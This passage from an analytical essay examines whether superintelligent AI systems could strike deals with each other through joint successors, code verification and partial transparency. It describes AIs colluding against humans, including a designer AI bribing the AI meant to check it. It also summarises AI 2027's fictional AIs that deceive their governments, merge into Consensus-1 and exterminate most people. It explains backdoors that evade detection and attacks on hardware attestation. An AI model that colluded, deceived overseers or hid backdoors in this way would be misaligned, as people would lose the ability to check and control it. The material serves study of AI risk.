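Suppose A wants paperclips, B wants staples, and each cares less about additional items the more it already has. Let U_A = √*x* and U_B = √(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share of all resources spent on paperclips. The successor divides the resources equally if *w* = ½ and spends 80% on paperclips if *w* = ⅔. A and B still have to bargain over *w*, but once they have agreed on it and handed over their resources, neither has to keep watching the other.

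According to Dai, the systems only have to check the successor once, while they are building it. He thought this would be much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running. If he is right, premise 2 is stronger than necessary, because two systems that can't read each other at all could still make a deal, provided both understand the system they are building together.

Dai also considered minds that can't merge in this way but can modify themselves. They could all adopt the same compromise goal, but each would have to verify that the others had really changed, perhaps with the help of a trusted third party. He noted that this might stop when two groups are left, since there would be no third party to help them. If AIs can build joint successors, he thought any society of them might voluntarily merge into one.

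In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai suggested that AI systems might coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can, with merging as one example. If so, he argued, they wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, which would undermine Robin Hanson's hope that the same laws would protect people. He also thought that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could not merge with one that doesn't, so systems built to stay under human control might lose out to systems that can combine.

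A reader objected that an AI's goals may not exist as a separate function that could be averaged, and may instead be spread through a neural network in a form that is hard to write down. Dai answered that the systems could isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals, without writing those goals down, and have a successor optimise a weighted average of the parts' outputs. He conceded that they would probably have to look inside those parts to bargain over the weights in that average. He expected systems with separable goals to outcompete any whose goals could not be separated. This assumes that having separable goals would not make a system much less capable, and he offered no evidence for that.

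People have done something a little like building a joint successor. Noble families arranged marriages to avoid damaging conflicts, and parents pass on some of their values to the children who will inherit their property. But children don't reliably want what their parents agreed on, and parents usually hand over their property as late as they can. Superintelligences would choose what their joint successor wants and give it everything at the start.

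### Why a weighted average can fail

Less than two months after his first message, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, found a problem with the proposal. Two systems that are rational in the standard sense of maximising expected utility may be unable to agree on a successor that is also rational in that sense.

In his example, one AI gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise. The other has the same goal for staples. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or take half the universe each. A deal would therefore help them, and a fair one would give each about an even chance of getting its 60%.

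A paperclip AI and a staple AI can't ensure a fair choice between their goals by building a successor that maximizes an average of their utility functions. Suppose the successor would succeed with probability 0.80 if it pursued paperclips and 0.78 if it pursued staples. With equal weights, the expected utility is 0.40 for paperclips and 0.39 for staples, so it always chooses paperclips. The staple AI can foresee this and refuses to merge. Raising the weight on staples slightly makes the successor always choose staples, so the paperclip AI refuses instead. The successor would be willing to pursue either goal only if the weights made the two options exactly equal, and even then it would have no reason to choose fairly.

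Both AIs might accept a successor that tosses a fair coin and pursues whichever goal wins. The paperclip AI would then have a 40% chance of success and the staple AI a 39% chance. But under the standard theory, a gamble is worth the average of its possible outcomes, so it can never be worth more than the best of them. With equal weights, the coin toss is worth 0.395 to the successor and making paperclips is worth 0.40, so the successor would have to violate the theory to prefer the toss. The original AIs could instead program it to toss the coin once and then keep only the winning goal, but they would be choosing that program by a rule that doesn't follow from any weighted average of the two goals.

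Different beliefs can cause the same problem. In Dai's second example, two AIs find a locked safe and can pay $1 to try a combination. Each values the contents at 3 units and the best other use of $1 at 2. Each is 90% sure of a different combination. On its own, each AI expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from trying its guess, which is better than 2. If they merge and average their beliefs, the successor gives each guess a 45% chance, expects only 1.35 units from trying it, and leaves the safe alone. Both AIs foresee this and refuse to merge.

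Dai concluded that we shouldn't expect AI systems to stay within the standard definition of rationality, which theorists developed for individuals rather than for systems that represent groups. Mergers are still possible given these examples, but the parties may have to agree on something more complicated than a set of weights, such as when to toss a coin or whose beliefs to use for which decision, and then check that the successor will follow the agreement.

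### A war that a die roll could replace

Even a fair division is useless if the stronger party can ignore it. In the discussion under Dai's 2019 post, one participant suggested that wars happen only when the two sides disagree about who would win, since otherwise they would agree to the likely result and avoid the damage of fighting. Better forecasting would then be enough to keep AI systems from going to war. Another participant replied that this assumes they can enforce the agreement.

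Suppose two countries, A and B, both know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9, and that a war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead, with A taking over B on nine of the ten numbers. This gives both the same chances as a war and saves each of them $1 trillion. But if A loses the roll, it still has its army and can go to war. B's chance of being taken over is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

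To see how this affects B's decision, suppose control of B is worth $20 trillion to either side. The table shows what each side expects to get, in trillions of dollars, assuming B surrenders peacefully whenever it loses the roll.

| | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| War | 17 | 1 |
| Die roll that binds both sides | 18 | 2 |
| Die roll that A can ignore | 19.7 | 0.1 |

Both sides prefer a binding roll to war. If A can ignore the result, B does better to fight at once, so they go to war even though neither wanted to and they agree exactly on how likely each is to win. B could instead surrender in return for payment, but A could take the payment back after the takeover.

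A joint successor can solve this problem if A and B hand over their armies before it announces the result of the die roll. If A then loses, it has nothing left to attack with. The successor could also skip the die and divide the $20 trillion directly. Any division that gives A more than $17 trillion and B more than $1 trillion is better for both than war. A and B then have to trust the program they have just built instead of each other's future behaviour.

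Rival powers that agree to replace their AIs with a common successor also have to get through the handover. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, describes how they could do it step by step. If one side reneges when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new system, as well as everything the other side has. If each power starts with a strength of 100, the side that reneges would be fighting with 70 against 130.

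The method can also work between unequal powers. Suppose A has a strength of 90 and B has 10. If A reneged when the handover was 30% complete, it would have 63 against 37 and would probably win. But its position would be worse than before the handover, when it had 90 against 10. If A preferred the deal to a war then, it has even more reason to prefer it now. This calculation assumes that strengths can be added together, that neither side is growing quickly, and that each side can see what the other has replaced. In *AI 2027*, either side could hide a datacentre running its old AI, but once most of its infrastructure runs the successor, the successor will search for the hidden datacentre and expose it.

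These deals work only if the builders can give a new superintelligence the goals they intend. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that this is impossible today but would be easy once somebody has solved how to align superintelligences, because a system that reliably follows a written specification could just as reliably follow a treaty. The AIs would have to solve this problem too. In a response to the scenario, Gatlen argues that an advanced AI might be afraid to build even its own direct successor without strong guarantees about what that successor would want. Such an AI would presumably be at least as reluctant to build a superintelligence with a rival.

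### A promise to whoever checks the work

In item 35 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes a deal in which the systems stay separate. People have one AI design something and another check the design, hoping the two will keep each other honest. Both secretly have goals of their own. The designer doesn't know the checker's goals, but it can commit to sharing half of what it gains with any checker that lets its design through. This offer can appeal to almost any checker, because half the universe is useful for almost any goal.

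Suppose the designer gains 100 units if its design goes through. If the checker rejects the design, the checker gets 20 units and the designer gets nothing. The designer promises to split the 100 evenly, which would give each of them 50, and both prefer that to a rejection. But this runs into the commitment problem again. Once the design is through, the designer would get 50 more by keeping everything, and there is no court to enforce the promise and no second round in which to punish the designer for breaking it. The checker can foresee this, so it rejects the design and takes the 20.

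Yudkowsky's answer relies on logical decision theory, a family of theories in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. The checker lets the design through only if it predicts that the designer will share. A designer that follows logical decision theory treats its choice as determining both this prediction and its later action. It compares the 50 it gets if it is the kind of system that shares with the 0 it gets if it isn't, so it shares. Players in a program game make the same comparison when they decide which program to submit, but the designer never submits anything and could still change its mind. A more common view judges a choice only by what it causes. On that view, sharing is a pure loss, because the checker has already decided by the time the designer has to share.

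Yudkowsky gives a version that doesn't rely on logical decision theory. The design includes a joint successor, a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the designer and the checker, and a superhuman checker can see that it will. The successor carries out the division, so the designer doesn't have to keep a promise.

In the version with a promise, neither system needs a copy of the other's code. Yudkowsky describes systems that coordinate by reasoning about "probability distributions" over each other's code. The checker can consider many programs that the designer might be running, use what it knows about how the designer was built and has behaved to judge how likely each one is, and work out what each would do. If the programs that share have a total probability of 70%, the checker expects 0.7 × 50 = 35 units from letting the design through, which is better than 20.

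Even when the checker's estimate is favourable, the designer has reason to keep its promise only if breaking it would have made the checker noticeably more suspicious. Suppose the checker would instead arrive at 70% for any designer that seemed roughly trustworthy, whether or not that designer would really share. A designer that keeps everything then gets 100 and one that shares gets 50, so the designer has no reason to share and the 70% is far too high. Yudkowsky therefore requires the checker to verify the commitment, which he says excludes human-level intelligences.

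### Would superintelligences think alike?

Some proponents argue that superintelligences could reach deals without even studying each other. They claim that for any situation and goal, some action is most likely to achieve the goal, and that getting better at making decisions means getting better at predicting which action that is. Because all the systems make predictions about the same world, those that keep improving their reasoning should come to reason in similar ways, however different they were at first. Each could then predict the others by examining its own thinking. If it concluded that it would join a deal and share the gains fairly, it could infer that the others would too, and they could all reach the deal without exchanging messages.

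The same proponents compare this to two criminals who have agreed to say they were in a café. If they know each other well enough, they can give matching answers even when police ask them separately what they ate. If they know each other even better, they don't need to agree on the café beforehand. A third suspect whom they hardly know will tell a different story, even if neither of them meant to leave him out. Humans would be in his position because they can't reproduce how a superintelligence thinks.

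One of the systems might only pretend to go along with the deal. Those who expect such deals reply that a system that found betrayal worthwhile would have to expect all the others to find it worthwhile too. On their view, no system could then trust another and all would end up worse off, so the reasoning that leads to betrayal can't be the best. Hofstadter argues for superrationality in the same way.

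The weak point is the step from accurate beliefs to identical decisions. Two excellent forecasters can agree on tomorrow's weather while using very different methods, and two systems that want different things can agree about all the facts and still act differently. Predictable systems also don't necessarily cooperate, since two copies of "always defect" predict each other perfectly. The argument therefore works only if superintelligences converge on something like logical decision theory and also on the same division of the gains, since a program game has many equilibria. In the discussion under Dai's 2019 post, a commenter expected the opposite, because AI systems could have a much wider range of goals and ways of thinking than humans do, which might make them less predictable to one another than people are. Both claims are about minds that don't exist yet. The convergence claim is also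 strongest for perfect reasoners, while the first systems able to make such a deal would still be imperfect.

### The treaty in *AI 2027*

The race ending of *AI 2027* describes a joint successor in the most detail. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has an AI called Agent-5, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has one called DeepCent-2. Neither AI has the goals its makers intended, and the two AIs' goals differ. In early 2028, DeepCent-2 recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same if it could. The two agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Each then warns its government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both governments give their AIs more control over the military and new factories.

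In 2029, after a huge arms buildup, the American and Chinese governments make peace. Their AIs propose the central part of the treaty, which is to replace both of them with Consensus-1, a new system they design together. Under international monitoring, the United States replaces all the chips that run Agent-5. Consensus-1's official goal is for America, China and everyone else to flourish, but it actually serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals. The monitors can confirm that the new system has replaced the old one, but they can't determine its goals.

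For a while people seem to get what they were promised. There are cures for most diseases, a generous basic income and no war, and most people come to believe the AIs are on their side. Consensus-1 waits because waiting makes its success more certain. In mid-2030, when humans have become an obstacle to its expansion, it releases biological weapons that kill most of them within hours, and drones kill most of the survivors. It keeps scans of some of the victims' brains.

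Kokotajlo and colleagues offer this as one plausible course of events. They compare predicting the strategy of such systems to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. Gatlen finds the cooperation between the two AIs implausible because Agent-5 is so much more powerful and negotiating would be difficult. This objection has some force, since DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman in early 2028, while by the middle of the year Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field. A weaker party can still get a small share if the stronger one would lose a lot by fighting it, as B can in the war example, but the scenario doesn't explain how the two AIs settle on their shares or why Agent-5 doesn't wait until its rival is no longer a threat.

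In a later scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two AIs with goals of their own, one of them Chinese, first cooperate because neither can seize power alone. When this is about to change, they negotiate with a third AI, Elara-3, which bargains on behalf of the United States. They agree that the Chinese AI will get 50% of space, its ally 25%, and Elara-3 and the people it serves the other 25%. The three AIs design a new AI, again called Consensus-1, to enforce the agreement. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, so factories must first make new chips that can run nothing else, which the AIs expect to take nearly a year. For the first few months, the treaty requires governments to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. Even at the end, the AIs are only fairly certain that Consensus-1 will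 honour their deal.

The second scenario is weak evidence that such deals are likely. Its author took the idea from *AI 2027*. He also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and one in which it served many nations, but ran into problems with both and wasn't sure whether this reflected the world or his own lack of imagination. The scenario does differ on who gets left out. Americans and their allies keep Earth and a quarter of space, because an AI that represents them helped to design the successor. The Chinese government also signed the public treaty, but its AI had told it nothing about the agreement to divide up space, and the government is later overthrown.

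## Whether one AI system can verify another

Every deal of this kind requires one system to check another, or both to check the successor they build. People usually call this reading the source code, but it involves several tasks, and a system could succeed at any one of them and fail at the rest. Suppose A shows B a program that would keep their agreement. B has to confirm that the program will control what A does. B also has to understand the program, prove what it will do in the situations that matter, and rule out a hidden trigger that would make it do something else.

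### Is the code shown the code that runs?

Code is easy to copy, so A can send B a cooperative program and run a different one. A could also run the cooperative program while B is inspecting it and replace it the next day, or put it in charge of the datacentre B knows about and keep a second system on hidden hardware. None of this can happen in a program game, where by definition the submitted program chooses the action. Real AI systems would need some technology to ensure that the program B inspects is the one that chooses A's actions.

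The closest existing technology is remote attestation. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip whose memory stays encrypted, so that even the machine's operating system can't read or alter its contents. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. If A runs its program on such a chip, B can check it as follows.

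1. The chip computes a digest of the software it loads. This is a short string that would almost certainly be different if anyone had changed the software.
2. The chip signs the digest with a secret key, and the manufacturer vouches for that key.
3. B computes the digest of the program it has read, compares it with the signed one and checks the signature.

The method also works for model weights. In the service described in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), the attested software contains the expected digests of the model's files and refuses to load weights that don't match them.

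Attestation for AI is improving quickly. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), published in April, the protected mode on graphics chips did not yet work across several chips, while the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands. The Blackwell benchmark, published in August, covers systems in which the protection extends to several linked chips. Encrypting the link between processor and graphics chip also adds little delay, slowing a small language model by under 7% and a larger one by almost nothing, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

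The same survey explains that chipmakers achieved this low cost partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks. The TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, exploits that weakness. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attacker places a small piece of hardware between a memory chip and its slot and takes over the operating system. Within minutes, the protections of all three major chipmakers can no longer be trusted. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* adds that the researchers forged an attestation with nonsensical measurements, which still passed at Intel's highest level of trust. Intel and AMD both treat such attacks as out of scope. Researchers have also used stolen keys to pass NVIDIA's checks while running work on graphics chips outside the protected area.

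An ordinary cloud customer may find this risk acceptable, because the cloud company has a reputation to lose and little reason to open up its own servers. Between rival superintelligences, however, the party under suspicion owns the machine, has a strong reason to attack it, and would probably be better at doing so than any human. B would also have to trust the manufacturer, or whoever has taken control of the manufacturer's factories. Superintelligences might build much tougher chips, since they would have more at stake than a cloud customer and could accept a larger slowdown, but those chips would have to withstand attackers as capable as the superintelligences that built them.

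Even perfect attestation would cover only the machine that produced it. It would not show that A has no other machines, or that the attested program controls A's factories and weapons. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), attestation also shows only how the system was launched. If the approved program can download new instructions or rewrite itself, B has to work out from the program's code what it might become.

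A might also refuse to show its code, because a rival could search it for weaknesses. One suggestion is for each side to write a separate negotiating program and submit it to a closed environment, where the two programs read each other and only the verdict comes out. This protects the original systems' secrets, but the verdict is useful only if something forces A and B to act on it.

A joint successor would itself carry out the agreement, and A and B could watch each other build it. A simple model shows why they would then hand over their resources. In the model, a trusted workshop builds a machine to run whatever program A and B both submit. The program cooperates on behalf of both if both have handed it control of their moves, and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used earlier, A and B get 2 points each if both hand over control. If only B does, the machine defects on B's behalf, so A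 gets at most 0.

The model assumes that the workshop is trustworthy, and one advocate of joint construction conceded that the technology was an assumption. In practice, A and B would have to supply the parts and tools themselves, inspect each other's, and confirm that nothing had been left out of the transfer.

### Can a trained network be read?

Even if B is certain that it has the right program, a neural network would give it only billions or trillions of numbers, none of which means much on its own. Programmers write ordinary software as readable source code, which a compiler turns into the version that runs. A trained network has no equivalent source code. Its weights come from the training program, the data, the random starting values and even details of how the hardware scheduled the work. Someone could have all of these and still not know why the network does what it does.

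Marcellino objects that if an AI's "source code" is a neural network, it is unclear whether superintelligences could feasibly prove things about each other's code at all. Another sceptic compares the proposal to humans coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans, and thinks it would need much better interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. An AI could instead run a copy of the other AI to see what it does, but the same sceptic thinks AIs would find it hard to contain the copy safely, for the same reasons that humans do.

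The comparison with brain scans understates how much access B would have. An MRI scan gives a blurred picture of brain activity, and nobody can reset a brain to an earlier state. B would have the exact value of every weight, and could run the network a million times from the same starting point, changing one number each time. But human researchers already have this kind of access to the networks they train, and they still can't fully explain them. As of 2026, they can find patterns inside a language model that correspond to particular concepts, and see how the output changes when they strengthen or suppress those patterns. They can also trace some of the steps behind particular answers. These methods partly explain the cases researchers choose to examine, but to rule out betrayal, B would also need to know about cases that nobody thought to examine.

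A common reply is that superintelligences won't be neural networks like today's. One of Marcellino's readers doubted that AI systems would still be such networks deep into an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly design better ones. A system that wanted to make deals would have a good reason to rebuild itself in a form others could read. *Constructability*, a proposal from 2024, describes how humans might start on this. They would have language models write an AI in plain code, one readable change at a time, instead of training a network and then trying to interpret it. In the most ambitious version, an advanced model would write its own replacement in plain code, though the proposal's proponents say this may not be possible yet.

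*Provably Safe AI* includes a similarly hopeful scenario, in which people fine-tune a language model in 2025 to produce verified software and hardware, and the world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear. This did not happen in 2025. However, AI systems have become much better at formal proof. The Lean proofs of Duclaux and colleagues run to about 159,000 lines, most of which AI models wrote in about two months. Nobody has to trust the models, because Lean checks every step.

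These proofs were about tiny programs that do little more than search for a proof or simulate an opponent. Nobody knows whether the abilities of a large network can be rewritten as readable code. Much of what a network has learned may consist of millions of weak regularities with no shorter description, so the plain-code version would be as unreadable as the weights. A system might then keep its unreadable parts for making predictions and use a small readable program to control its commitments. B would have to check that the readable program actually controls those commitments, and that the rest of the system can't give it false information about whether the deal's conditions have been met.

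### Can behaviour be proved from code?

An AI system that can read another system's code can't always predict what that code will do. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behavior has a given property, if some programs have that property and others don't. Cooperating with a particular other program is such a property.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish running. Suppose B had a checker that could always tell whether a program ever cooperates. For any program Q, we could write a new program with the instructions "run Q, and when it finishes, cooperate". The new program cooperates only if Q finishes. B's checker could therefore tell whether Q finishes, whatever program Q is, which Turing showed to be impossible.

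This rules out a checker that works on every program, but B doesn't need one. B can use a checker that sometimes returns "can't tell" and refuse any program that gets this result. If A wants the deal, it will write a program that passes. FairBot and its relatives are programs of this kind, simple enough that other programs can prove what they will do. In the general method, called proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program attaches a proof that it meets some requirement, and the recipient only has to check the proof, which is usually far easier than finding one. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* suggests a role for formal verification among AI agents that pass useful code to each other.

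With a neural network, the main difficulty is the number of possible inputs, not Rice's theorem. A network that reads a text of fixed length and produces one output always finishes, so in principle B could try every input. But if a text has 1,000 positions and each can hold any of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts. B therefore needs a proof that covers all of them at once, and there may be no such proof of manageable length.

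B also has to specify what to prove. This is simple in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation is one of two symbols that a program can output, but a real agreement might require A to leave half of all resources alone. To prove that A's program will do this, B would need a mathematical description of resources, of A's machinery and of everything that could happen to either. If that description were wrong, A could break the agreement despite the proof.

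Duclaux and colleagues found another difficulty, which affects even small programs written to be provable. Many programs do one thing if a search succeeds and another if it fails, so predicting them may require proving that the search will fail. When the search covers all proofs of up to *k* characters, the shortest proof that it found nothing can be longer than *k* characters. They show this with a program they call AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most *k* characters that it defects against itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

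1. Suppose AntiBot finds such a proof. It then cooperates, so the proof was wrong. This can't happen in a sound proof system, so AntiBot finds no proof.
2. Because its search fails, AntiBot defects. The statement it was trying to prove is therefore true.
3. Now suppose somebody could show, in at most *k* characters, that AntiBot's search fails and that it therefore defects. This would be a proof that AntiBot defects, and short enough for the search to have found it. But the search found nothing, so any such proof must be longer than *k* characters.

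A longer proof does exist, because the system can in principle go through all of the finitely many strings in the search. How much longer it has to be is an open question, closely related to how many characters a formal system needs to prove that it contains no contradiction of up to *n* characters. Logicians know that this takes at least *n*^ε characters for some ε above zero, but Duclaux and colleagues know of no proof that roughly *n* characters would be enough.

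This can decide whether two programs cooperate. CupodTrollBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent is CupodBot. Against DupocBot it finds no such proof, so it cooperates. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove that CupodTrollBot will, which means proving within its own limit of *k* characters that CupodTrollBot's search, which has the same limit, fails. Nobody knows whether such a proof fits within the limit. If it does, both programs get 2 points. If it doesn't, DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets −1.

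DupocBot could avoid the problem by searching much further than its opponent. PrudentBot solved a similar problem by using a stronger proof system, but Duclaux and colleagues note that programs with limited searches can only use a larger limit. If two systems each need to prove that the other's search fails, they can't both have the larger limit. They would do better to use programs like DupocBot, which cooperate because a search succeeds. That is a reasonable rule for a designer, but it excludes any system that keeps its word unless it discovers a good reason not to, and most people would describe a trustworthy partner that way.

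### Can hidden behaviour be ruled out?

So far we have assumed that A's program might be hard to understand, but that A has not tried to make it misleading. A system that plans to break a deal could hide the plan in its own weights. Computer scientists study a simpler version of this called a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes a model's output when the input contains a secret signal.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a model that decides on loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key, which it can use to change a few digits of any application so that the model approves it. The company could sell these changes to people who would otherwise be refused. The bank's tests won't reveal the backdoor, because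 the altered applications almost never occur by chance.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that in some cases no efficient test can reveal a backdoor in a model. Their two kinds of result differ in how much the verifier can see. If the verifier can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, the trainer can put an undetectable backdoor in any model. The trainer adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model's output differs from the original's. A verifier who could read the model might notice the extra component.

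Their other result applies even if the verifier has the weights and all the training data, but it covers far fewer models. Some use random Fourier features, a method that passes the data through randomly chosen waves and then fits a simple model to the results. The others are neural networks with a single hidden layer. In both cases, the trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers.

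Both results rest on assumptions from cryptography. Digital signatures require only that some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse. The case of random Fourier features assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The case of one-layer networks assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a small group of points, all linked to each other, hidden among many randomly linked points. Most cryptographers believe such assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

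*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out a weakness in one of the two constructions from the 2022 work that survive full inspection. People without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that work even better than the trainer's, so the key gives the trainer no advantage. Later researchers extended the idea to a class of language models, but only with cryptographic methods that are far too slow to use. In that work, even the models without a backdoor must contain scrambled code.

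Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor works in networks with many layers. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. The trainer chooses the random matrix together with a secret vector **z**. Adding **z** to any input gives a different input that the network maps to almost the same output. In one test, the trainer could alter a picture of an ankle boot so that the network mapped it much closer to the original than it mapped another picture of a boot.

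No test can reliably detect this backdoor, however much computing power it uses, because honest and backdoored training produce almost the same range of networks with almost the same probabilities. How close the two are depends on how much the first layer compresses its input. If that layer reduces a million numbers to 100, a test can beat guessing by about one percentage point, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

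With unlimited computing power, B could still try every possible vector until it found one that works as **z** does, and then guard against that weakness. But honestly trained networks of this type also contain such vectors, so finding one would not show that A had cheated, or even that A knew about the weakness.

These theorems are about models that sort or compare inputs, which are very different from a superintelligence that plans and negotiates. Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor can make two inputs look alike but can't make a network carry out a complicated plan. Still, the theorems show that complete access to a model isn't always enough to find what its maker has hidden. Testing has the same weakness as simulation. As Duclaux and colleagues point out, it can deter A only if A's program can't tell the tests from the real situation.

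B might be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Its simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo *n*, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find 3 + 4 modulo 10 safely, B can choose a random number, such as 5, and ask the program for 3 + 5, which is 8, and for 4 − 5, which is 9 modulo 10. B then asks for 8 + 9, which gives 7. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 3 + 4 wrong when asked directly.

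The same approach extends to models that predict quantities. If the true answer depends on the inputs in a roughly linear way, the user can choose two random points on a straight line with the suspicious input, get the model's predictions for those points, and extrapolate to the input. The user repeats this several times and takes the median. The backdoor has no effect, because the attacker can corrupt only a small share of points and can't predict which ones the user will pick. The method also works for polynomials and for some simple yes-or-no functions, such as shallow decision trees.

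This method depends on the right answers following a simple pattern that the attacker didn't choose. Addition has such a pattern, but nobody knows of one for how a superintelligence should act during a negotiation. If B knew enough about the right decisions to clean A's decisions this way, it would already have a good idea of what a trustworthy system would do, and the two might do better to build that system.

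*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a game in which an attacker changes a function's output on one randomly chosen input, and a defender has to notice when that input arrives. An efficient defence exists for decision trees of reasonable size. But if a strong form of program scrambling is possible, none exists for circuits of reasonable size, a class broad enough to cover almost any practical computation. Whether one AI system can protect itself against another therefore depends on how the other's program is written, which the other system can choose.

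### When both systems are superintelligent

Some of these obstacles look like gaps in human knowledge. A superintelligence might understand neural networks far better than people do, or find ways to make its successors readable. It could certainly write and check long proofs faster. It might even find an efficient algorithm for the lattice problems, and the backdoors that depend on them would then no longer be safe. But Rice's theorem and the argument about AntiBot hold for any verifier, however intelligent, and the honest and backdoored networks in the work of Bogdanov and colleagues are nearly identical no matter who examines them.

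Greater intelligence also helps the system being inspected. As the inspector gets better at finding hidden plans, the other system may get better at hiding them. These improvements may not cancel out, but the inspector can't assume it will be ahead just because it is superintelligent.

B's main advantage is that it can insist on a program that is easy to check and refuse anything else, so it doesn't have to work out what any program A chooses will do. It might accept only a short program with a proof attached, running on a machine that both have watched from the start. If part of the new system has to be trained, A and B can generate the random numbers together. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed this in 2022 because the backdoors that survived full inspection were hidden entirely in the trainer's random choices. They warn that it works only if both sides have agreed on the training method.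 If A has expertise that B lacks, A might hide something in the method itself. This danger is smaller between equals than between a superintelligence and a human.

The mathematics is therefore a bigger problem for two superintelligences reading each other's existing code than for building a new system that both can check. A and B would still have to hand everything over to the new system, and no proof about its code would reveal a datacentre that A had kept back. Suppose each starts with a strength of 100 and A secretly keeps 5. The new system would have 195, so A would be foolish to challenge it in an open fight. But if attack is much easier than defence, as Thiessen argues, 5 might be enough, and B would have to search everywhere A could have hidden resources before it could safely sign the agreement.

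## How much systems must know about each other to cooperate

Premise 2 only requires the systems to know enough about each other to make a deal worth the risk. Two AI systems might only need to see each other's answers to test questions, or to know that the same company made them both. Researchers have recently begun to study how much of this information is enough, first in mathematical models and then with real language models.

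### Beliefs instead of code

Duclaux and colleagues extended the program game to partial transparency, where each player has only some information about the other's program. The players still submit programs from a fixed list, but A's program now receives a belief as input instead of B's program. The belief assigns a probability to each program B might have submitted, and it depends on which one B actually submitted. If A learns nothing, the belief is the same whatever B submits, and if A learns everything, the belief gives B's actual program a probability of 1.

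Each program also has a caution level, a number between 0 and 1. For each possible opponent, the program works out whether it would cooperate if it were certain of facing that opponent. It then adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least its caution level.

Suppose A submits a version of DupocBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. A's program assigns a 50% probability to B being DupocBot, 35% to CooperateBot and 15% to DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, which have a combined probability of 0.85. It therefore cooperates if its caution level is 0.8 and defects if the level is 0.9.

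This version of DupocBot is no longer safe from exploitation. If B really submitted DefectBot in this example, A's program would still cooperate at a caution level of 0.8, and A would get −1.

### When nobody can notice a change

Cooperation in a program game depends on player B noticing if player A switches to a program that defects. Under partial transparency, B may not notice. Duclaux and colleagues define a player as having undetectable deviations if, for any program the player might submit and any belief it might receive, there is another program that looks exactly the same to the opponent and takes whatever action the player wants.

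A short proof shows that if both players have undetectable deviations and each settles on a single program, the possible equilibrium outcomes when they can read each other's code are the same as when they simply choose actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

1. Suppose that A's and B's programs form an equilibrium, but A could do better against B's action by taking a different one.
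2. Since A has undetectable deviations, A can submit another program that looks the same to B and takes the better action.
3. B's program receives the same belief as before, so it acts as before. A's belief also stays the same, because it depends only on B's program. The new program therefore takes the better action against the same action by B.
4. A has gained by switching, so the original programs were not an equilibrium after all.

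The same reasoning applies to B. In any equilibrium, each player's action must therefore be a best reply to the other's, so the pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game. Every Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game can also be reached with programs, because players can submit ones that ignore their beliefs and take the equilibrium actions.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player with undetectable deviations is enough to rule out cooperation. If only A has them, the proof still shows that A defects in every equilibrium of this kind, even though A can read B perfectly. B would get −1 by cooperating with a defector but can guarantee at least 0 by submitting DefectBot, so B defects too.

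The definition is demanding because it covers every program and every belief, but the proof uses only one replacement program, the one that would benefit A in the given situation. An undetectable backdoor that made A defect in that situation would break the deal, even if B could detect every other change to A's program.

### A threshold among eight programs

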